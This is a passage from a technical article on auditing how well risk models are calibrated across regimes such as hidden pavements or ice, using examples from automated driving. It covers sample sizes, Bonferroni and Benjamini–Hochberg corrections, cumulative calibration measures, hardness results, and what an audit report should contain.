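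Fractional counting has an advantage for safety guarantees. If a controller is used on the same populations in different proportions, its weight $w(x)$ is a sum of the membership probabilities, each multiplied by a constant. A model that is unbiased against each membership probability is therefore unbiased under any new mix of the populations.

The obvious procedure is to identify the clusters first and then calibrate the model in each. Dai and colleagues instead calibrate it for all plausible clusterings at once. Over $T$ predictions, the total error in the worst cluster and level set then grows like $T^{1/2}$, while the bound they obtain for the two-step procedure grows like $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is an average of 0.1 points against 1 point after a million predictions. Their method also works when the clusters overlap too much to separate. (It can beat the $T^{2/3}$ limit on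 online multicalibration because that limit adds up the errors in all level sets, while this measure counts only the worst one.)

A search through data can find regimes that no expert would have imagined, but only if the records contain enough harm to reveal them; a log from a warm city, for example, contains no ice. Clustering also groups records mainly by the features that vary most, which may not be the dangerous ones, so a street with a parked van may be grouped with ordinary streets. Dai and colleagues' results assume that no population is very small, so they offer little for the rarest regimes.

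Three invented dangers show how the approaches complement each other:

| Danger | Hazard analysis | The controller's weights | Search through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ice, with a log from a warm city | Finds it, because engineers know about ice | Reveal it only if the developers know the controller will drive on ice | Misses it |
| A confusing road layout that is common in the log | Probably misses it | Miss it unless the controller meets it unusually often | Finds it, given enough collisions |
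| Short cuts that drivers avoid but the planner likes | Probably misses them | Reveal them | Probably misses them |

It seems sensible to combine the regimes from all three sources and then use decisions to rank them.

### Rules for every regime

Wherever a regime comes from, someone must be able to recognise it before the outcome. If the aim is to correct the model's probabilities, the regime must be identifiable from the model's own inputs. An auditor can also use other information, such as readings from a road-surface thermometer that the car lacks. Recalibration may then be unable to correct a calibration gap that the auditor finds on ice, but developers can learn from it which sensor the car needs.

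Developers should also choose the regimes before they see the test data. If they search 1,000 regions of 100 approaches each, and the model's stated risk of 0.2% is correct in all of them, about 17 regions will still contain two or more collisions by chance, at least ten times the expected 0.2. Developers who find regimes by searching one dataset therefore have to test them on another.

A regime must be large enough to test. If it is too small, developers can collect targeted data or merge it with others that have the same cause. For example, they could combine pavements hidden by vans with pavements hidden by bus shelters. Merging can hide miscalibration, however, because errors in the two parts may cancel.

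Severity should count as well as frequency. A simple way to rank regimes is to multiply the share of the controller's cases in the regime by the largest plausible gap and by the severity of the harm. Suppose 10% of a car's cases involve manoeuvring in car parks, where the model might understate the risk of a scrape by 2 points. Another 1% involve hidden pavements, where it might understate the risk of hitting someone by 4.8 points. Without severity, the car parks look about four times as important. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a scrape, the hidden pavements are 240 times as important.

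### The regime nobody listed

Developers who choose regimes carefully can still face two problems that need different solutions: their list may omit the regime that matters most, or the sensors may be unable to distinguish that regime from a safe one.

If the sensors can distinguish the regime, a richer family may include it. Developers can check every combination of the recorded features with little extra data, though in small regimes this will reveal only large calibration gaps. They can also use the Good–Turing method to estimate roughly how much remains undiscovered. If 30 types of dangerous encounter each appear exactly once in 100,000 independent drives, the chance that the next drive brings a new type is about 30 in 100,000. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any fault in the vehicle, requires this kind of evidence. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative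 Testing for ADAS & AD*, developers must prove that the system is safe in known scenarios and that unknown unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely.

This estimate applies only while conditions stay the same, and it does not predict what the new type will be. The EU regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to monitor incidents after approval. This monitoring can add scenarios to the list, in the worst case after someone has been hurt.

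No family of regimes helps with a regime that the sensors cannot distinguish. Suppose 5% of the wet-looking roads at night are icy, and the harm rate is 60% on those and 11.6% on the rest. A multicalibrated model correctly predicts the average, 14%. If the fleet moves to a colder city where 30% of such roads are icy, the actual rate rises to 26%, but the model still predicts 14%. Checking every regime that the car can recognise would not have revealed the problem in the original data. Ma and colleagues write that better calibration cannot recover a hazard outside the possibilities that the model represents.

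One reply is to give the controller a fallback for states it does not recognise. The EU regulation provides for a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, in which the vehicle stops in a safe condition, for example when it reaches the limits of its operating domain. Ma and colleagues describe gentler options, such as creeping forward for a better view or waiting. Let $r$ be the highest risk in the checked regimes, $u$ the share of cases in which the controller uses the fallback, and $f$ the risk of the fallback itself. Let $h$ be the share of cases in which the controller mistakes a dangerous state for a checked one. Even if all of those cases end in harm,

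$$\text{total risk} \le r + u f + h.$$

With $r$ at 0.2%, $u$ at 1%, $f$ at 2% and $h$ at 0.1%, the total is at most 0.32%. The fallback adds only 0.02 points, and the unnoticed states add five times as much. A fallback therefore helps only when the controller detects that it is needed. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the ensemble gave no warning, and hidden pavements look like ordinary streets. Making the controller quicker to trigger the fallback lowers $h$ but makes the vehicle stop more often, and under the EU regulation vehicles are also expected not to block traffic with too many of these manoeuvres.

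A wider margin can protect against dangers that neither the developers nor the sensors recognise. Suppose the controller never meets any state more than $W$ times as often as the data do. Then $w(x) \le W$ everywhere, and

$$E_\pi[p^*(X)] = E[w(X)\,Y] \le W\,E[Y].$$

If the harm rate in the data is 0.2% and $W$ is 5, the real risk is at most 1%, whatever regimes exist and whatever the model predicts. This also holds for hidden conditions such as ice, as long as the controller meets them at most $W$ times as often as they occur in the data. Developers can enforce part of the limit by, for example, forbidding any action that human drivers chose less than a fifth of the time in the same situation. That keeps the weight due to the choice of action at 5 or below, but it does not control which situations the car gets into.

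The margin becomes large when a controller behaves very differently from the drivers in the data. In the district full of vans, the controller met hidden pavements 20 times as often as those drivers did, so $W$ is 20 and the bound is 4%. Checking regimes allows a much smaller margin. Once the developers have measured the harm rates at hidden pavements and elsewhere, they can weight them by how often the controller actually meets each, which gives a risk of 1.1%. The margin then only has to cover differences within each regime. If no state is more than twice as common within its regime for the controller as it is in the data, the bound is 2.2%.

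## How can an audit tell a miscalibrated regime from chance?

An audit compares the number of harms a model predicts in each regime with the number that happened, using data not used to build or correct the model. The two numbers rarely match exactly, even for a perfect model, because the number of harms depends partly on chance. If a model predicts one collision in a regime and three happen, the model may be wrong, but three or more would happen about 8% of the time even if the model were correct.

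### How many visits one regime needs

Suppose a model states a risk of 0.2% throughout a regime with a mass of 1%, and no visit (a recorded case in the regime) has ended in harm. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ harmless visits is $(1-p)^n$. For $p$ = 0.2%, this falls to 5% at about 1,500 visits, so an audit that finds no harm in that many visits can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.2%.

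When $n$ visits produce no harms, a shortcut puts the upper limit on the harm rate at $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. For example, a hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of 3%.

If the stated 0.2% risk of harm is exactly right, 1,500 visits to the regime produce three harms on average and have only a 5% chance of producing none. An auditor who required zero harms would therefore fail nearly every correctly calibrated model.

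It is more useful to ask how many visits would expose a model that understates the risk. Let $p_0$ be the stated risk and $p_1$ the true one. The usual approximation is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 .$$

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the error, called the test's *power*. If the true rate is 0.4%, twice the stated one, the formula gives about 4,000 visits. Only one case in 100 falls in the regime, so an audit that samples cases at random would need about 400,000 of them.

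Over 4,000 visits, the model predicts 8 harms, while a true rate of 0.4% would produce 16 on average. An auditor who flags the model at 13 or more harms will wrongly flag a correct model about 6% of the time and detect the doubled risk 81% of the time. Raising the threshold to 14 lowers those rates to about 3% and 73%.

| True rate, when the model states 0.2% | Visits needed | Random cases needed |
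|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 550 | 55,000 |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.3% | 14,000 | 1.4 million |
| 0.25% | 53,000 | 5.3 million |

The formula is unreliable when the model predicts very few harms, so the first two rows come from exact binomial calculations. An audit can detect large errors, such as the one at hidden pavements, from relatively few cases, but most regimes have too few cases to reveal small ones.

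These tests assume that the model is right until the data show otherwise. A safety guarantee needs the opposite assumption, which requires a little more data. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.2% and the auditor wants to show that it is below 0.4%. The auditor needs about 5,000 visits for an 80% chance of success, and the regime passes if no more than 12 of them end in harm.

### Oversampling and when to reweight

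An auditor who collects data only from this regime needs just the 4,000 visits, a hundredth of the cases that random sampling would require. If those visits are typical of the regime, the harm rate measured in them needs no correction.

The auditor does have to reweight when estimating anything that mixes the regime with other cases. Suppose the audit contains 4,000 approaches to hidden pavements, where 5% end in a collision, and 4,000 other approaches, where about 0.15% do. The raw collision rate is 2.6%, thirteen times the true overall rate of 0.2%. To correct this, the auditor weights each case by its group's natural share divided by the group's share of the audit, which is 1%/50% = 0.02 for hidden pavements and 99%/50% = 1.98 for the rest. The weighted rate is 0.2%, and this estimate is about as precise as one from 5,400 random cases, although the audit used 8,000.

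Staged visits may also need reweighting within a regime. If a tenth of the natural visits happen at night but half of the staged ones do, the raw rate gives night too much weight, and the auditor has to reweight day and night to match the natural visits.

Staged visits also tend to come from a few convenient places, so they are not independent. With 100 visits to each of 40 streets and a correlation of 0.01 between visits to the same street, the 4,000 visits provide about as much information as 2,000 independent visits.

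### Hundreds of regimes at once

A 5% chance of a false alarm is tolerable for one regime, but an auditor who tests 300 regimes of a perfectly calibrated model at that rate will raise 15 false alarms on average.

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of regimes, here 300. Each test then has a 0.017% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one across all the tests stays below 5%. Detecting a doubled risk now takes roughly 13,000 visits per regime, about three times as many as without the correction.

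A looser standard limits the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the regimes by *p-value*, the chance that a correct model would look at least this bad. To limit the false share of alarms to 10% across 300 regimes, it finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k \times 10\%/300$, and flags the $k$ regimes with the smallest p-values. If it flags 20, the cut-off is 0.67%, forty times Bonferroni's. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses this procedure to flag groups of people whom a model serves badly. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that when no group violates the tolerance, every flag is false, so the procedure limits the chance of raising any alarm.

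The right standard depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly flagging one. They therefore allow a limited share of flags to be false, but want all the bounds they use to certify groups to hold at once. For example, they audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average, keeping the expected share of false flags to at most 10%.

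For certificates, the auditor can use the bootstrap, drawing many new samples from the audit data with replacement and recording the largest scaled error over all the groups in each sample. The 95th percentile of these maxima gives a margin that covers all the groups together. In a test on simulated data with 1,275 overlapping ranges of one feature, this method gave 95% confidence that a 90% prediction set had at least 80.2% coverage in every range of length 1, on a scale from 0 to 5. Overlapping groups share most of their cases, so their errors are correlated, and the bootstrap makes use of this correlation, which Bonferroni ignores.

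The method's margins are too wide to be useful for tiny regimes. In its simplest version, the margin grows with the inverse square of the regime's mass, so a regime with a mass of 1% gets a margin 10,000 times as wide as the one for all cases together. An ordinary interval would be only 10 times as wide. Cherian and Candès fix this for regimes above a minimum mass that the auditor chooses. If the minimum is 1%, a regime with a mass of 0.1% still gets a margin about 32 times as wide as the ordinary one.

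Ordinary confidence intervals can also be unreliable when counts are small. The *Wald* interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, shrinks to zero width when a regime has no observed harms. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical models, found in simulations that its Wald intervals contained the true value too rarely in groups of fewer than about 100. Only 57 of the 156 groups it assessed had enough data for adequate statistical power. For rare harms, exact binomial intervals are safer at any sample size.

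### A test for a regime nobody named

Corrections work for a fixed list. If the auditor searches the data for bad regimes, the search itself has to be part of the calculation. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, designed a test for this, aimed at cases where only a small group is miscalibrated. The version for understated risks works like this:

1. Split the audit data in two. On the first part, train several models to predict the error $Y - p(X)$ from the state.
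2. Sort the second part by predicted error, largest first.
3. Go down the sorted list and keep a running total of $(Y - p(X) - \delta)$ times the predicted error, where $\delta$ is the gap the auditor will tolerate. Record the highest point the total reaches for any of the error models.
4. Simulate new outcomes many times with harm probability $p(X) + \delta$, and find the highest point each time. Raise the alarm if the real peak exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

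The simulation searches over the same error models and the same cut-offs as the real test, so it already allows for the multiple comparisons.

Suppose the second part holds 20,000 approaches to crossings, each with a stated risk of 0.2%. The model predicts 40 collisions and 40 happen, so the totals match. But 10 of them are among the 200 approaches with a hidden pavement, where the model predicts 0.4. If an error model ranks those approaches first, the running total of collisions above the prediction climbs to 9.6 within the first 200 cases, then drifts back to zero. A test on this total could miss the problem, because over 20,000 cases chance alone takes it above 12 about one time in 20. Weighting each case by its predicted error solves this, since cases with a predicted error near zero hardly count. If the model were correct, three or more collisions would occur in the first 200 cases less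 than 1% of the time.

The test can detect a miscalibrated regime only if the error models find it. In simulations, Feng and colleagues audited a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and found that other random forests were poor at spotting its mistakes, while a different kind of model did better. Trying many error models reduces the test's power only slightly, because the loss grows with the logarithm of their number. Their test had more power than the alternatives throughout the simulations, and up to twice as much as tests that sort the cases into bins.

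The method was also applied to two real models, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. A hospital's readmission model overstated the risk for what seemed to be a small group of patients, since the running total peaked early. A toxic-comment classifier understated the risk of toxicity across a wide range of comments. A tolerance of 5 points would be useless for a stated risk of 0.2%. A smaller tolerance would still require the sample sizes above, because no method can detect a doubled risk from a handful of visits.

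The test is consistent with the theorems that rule out guarantees at every state. Feng and colleagues describe its logic as "innocent until proven guilty". In the second icy world, where harmful states follow no pattern, the test would almost always pass a model that is wrong everywhere.

### Is the gap large, and is it real?

An audit also needs a measure of error within a regime where the model states many different probabilities. The expected calibration error requires bins, and it is biased upwards in small samples because it adds up the absolute differences between stated and observed rates, and chance produces some difference in every bin. A model that correctly states a 5% risk for 1,000 visits would still show an error of about 1.7 points if the visits were split into ten equal bins.

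A flawed estimator can create false findings. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of deepfake detectors, first reported significant calibration gaps between groups of people, but these came from the way its estimator handled tied scores. With a corrected estimator, every group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and every interval for a difference between groups included zero. The audit had only 70 identities, too few to rule out smaller gaps.

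Tygert's cumulative measure avoids bins. Sort the $n$ cases in a regime by stated probability, add up outcome minus stated probability over every unbroken stretch of the list, and take the largest total in absolute value:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{i \le j}\,\Big|\sum_{k=i}^{j}\,(y_k - p_k)\Big| .$$

If the model were right, the total over the whole list, divided by $n$, would have a standard deviation of

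$$\sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k(1-p_k)} .$$

Tax and colleagues explain that $D$ shows whether the miscalibration is large, and $D/\sigma$ shows whether there is evidence of it. For a calibrated model with plenty of data, $D/\sigma$ averages about 1.6, so a $D$ of 0.05 may be chance if it equals 2σ but is overwhelming evidence of miscalibration if it equals 20σ.

Three invented regimes show how much the two answers can differ. The stated risk is 0.2% in each, so $D$ is the size of the gap if the auditor treats the tied cases as one block.

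| Regime | Visits | Harms | Gap | Gap divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway | 1,000,000 | 2,200 | 0.02 points | 4.5 |
| Roadworks | 100 | 1 | 0.8 points | 1.8 |
| Hidden pavement | 100 | 5 | 4.8 points | 10.7 |

The gap on the motorway is real but probably too small to matter, while the gap at the roadworks is forty times as large but may be due to chance. The scaled figure of 1.8σ for the roadworks makes chance look less likely than it is, because a normal distribution would put the probability of a gap at least that large at about 4%, while the exact probability of at least one harm in 100 visits is 18%.

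As data accumulate, $D$ converges to the true size of the error, while $\sigma$ keeps shrinking. A rule such as "fail above 3σ" will therefore eventually fail every imperfectly calibrated model, and it will pass almost any model on a small enough sample. Comparing an interval for the gap with a tolerance shows both whether the gap is distinguishable from chance and whether it is large enough to matter.

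For many regimes, *Measuring multi-calibration* takes the largest $D/\sigma$ among them and multiplies it by the $\sigma$ for all cases together, to return to the probability scale. The formula also accepts case weights, which suits oversampled data. The study uses models to predict which of 134,094 Californian households own a tablet computer, and checks groups as small as ten households. Recalibrating with isotonic regression cut the scaled measure from 0.057 to 0.017. The plain maximum of $D$ rose from 0.41 to 0.53, although the recalibrated model was better on every other measure. That maximum came from tiny groups where chance alone would give a $D$ of about 0.2.

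Scaling gives less weight to errors in small regimes, which is a drawback for safety. A regime with a mass of 1% and typical stated risks has a $\sigma$ ten times that of all cases, so the hidden pavements' gap of 4.8 points would count for no more than a 0.48-point error over the whole data. The regime with the highest scaled error has the strongest evidence of miscalibration, but it may not be the most dangerous one, so an auditor should keep the separate results for each regime.

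### What an audit cannot measure

Some summary measures cannot be estimated from any finite sample. A natural measure is the distance to multicalibration, the smallest average change to the model's probabilities that would make it perfectly multicalibrated. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues use a three-state example to show that an auditor cannot in general estimate this distance, however much data they have.

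Suppose a model predicts 50% for each of three equally common states, whose true risks are 80%, 20% and 80%. One regime contains the first two states, and the other contains the last two. Both regimes average 50%, so the model is multicalibrated and its distance from multicalibration is zero. If the third risk were 80.01%, the second regime would average 50.005%. A model that gives both states in a regime the same probability must use that regime's average, so doing this in both regimes would require two different probabilities for the middle state. Only the true risks would then satisfy both regimes, and the distance would jump to about 30 points. An auditor would have to know the third risk exactly to tell which distance is correct.

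Derhake and colleagues consider two replacements. The first multiplies each regime's distance to ordinary calibration by the regime's mass and takes the largest result. It changes smoothly with the true risks, but it can be tiny for a model that needs large changes before it is multicalibrated. The second also requires calibration in every intersection of the regimes, which removes the jump. But $k$ regimes can have about $2^k$ intersections, and the number of cases needed to distinguish an error of zero from an error of 50 points can then grow exponentially with $k$. The hard example is again the pair of icy worlds, with 50% in place of 30%. Estimation becomes possible with few regimes and enough mass in each intersection, though the proven bound on the number of cases needed is loose. The bound is about four billion cases for eight separate cells, the smallest with a mass of 1%, and an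 accuracy setting of 1 point.

The usual multicalibration error, which adds up mass times gap over the level sets of the worst regime, is hard to compute. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* considers an auditor with an ERM oracle, which searches for the regime that best fits any given weights. The gaps in one regime can be positive in some level sets and negative in others, so the auditor has to guess the pattern of signs before each search. A model with 100 stated probabilities has $2^{100}$ patterns. Okoroafor proves that no method can avoid this difficulty in general. Even approximating the error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast method would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This holds even for families of regimes that the oracle can search quickly.

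The proof uses the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node represents a stated probability, and choosing the sign for that probability means choosing the node's group.

The swap error lets the critic choose a regime separately for each stated probability, so the auditor can treat the probabilities one by one. Two searches per probability are enough, or 200 in this example. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so if it is low, the ordinary error is low too. However, for the family of thresholds on 20 sensor readings and an accuracy of 1 point, estimating the swap error takes about 17 times as many cases as estimating the ordinary error, ignoring constants and logarithms. A high swap error also doesn't show that the ordinary error is high, because the swap error can exceed it by a factor as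 large as the number of stated probabilities.

So for some families, training a multicalibrated model is easier than auditing one, because the trainer can choose a model whose errors are easy to control, while the auditor has to work with the model it is given. This difficulty doesn't arise when the family is short enough to list, since a computer can add up the gaps in each regime directly. A regulator with 300 named regimes will be limited by the number of visits long before it is limited by computing time.

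### What an audit report should state

A clean audit result has at least three possible explanations, according to *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026): there is no problem, the audit looked at the wrong features, or the groups were too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output looks the same in each case. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan tested their own audit tools on synthetic patient data with known flaws. One tool, meant to identify the cause of a disparity, was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of features, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases, and its output did not show that it had failed.

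An audit report should therefore give the raw counts for every regime and the size of error the audit could have detected. In this invented example, the model states a risk of 0.2% everywhere and the auditor tolerates up to 0.4%. Each of the four intervals has 98.75% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence that all four contain their true rates. The fifth column gives the true rate that the audit would have detected 80% of the time.

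| Regime | Visits | Harms (predicted) | Interval for the true rate | Detectable rate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pavement | 1,000 | 50 (2) | 3.4% to 7.0% | 0.9% | Risk understated |
| Wet road at night | 6,000 | 11 (12) | 0.07% to 0.37% | 0.4% | Within tolerance |
| Low sun | 900 | 0 (1.8) | 0 to 0.56% | 0.9% | Too thin to judge |
| Fog | 40 | 0 (0.1) | 0 to 12% | 7% | Too thin to judge |

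Low sun and fog do not pass, despite their perfect records. A report that listed only significant failures would have grouped them with wet roads at night, and a reader could have concluded from just 40 visits that fog was safe.

The report should also say when the auditor chose the regimes, how many they examined (including any they dropped), how they sampled and weighted the visits, and which formula and tolerance they used. If the developers use these data to correct the risk at hidden pavements, the next audit of that regime needs new visits. Until a regime has enough visits, a safety guarantee should use the upper end of the interval, which for fog is 12%, sixty times the stated risk.
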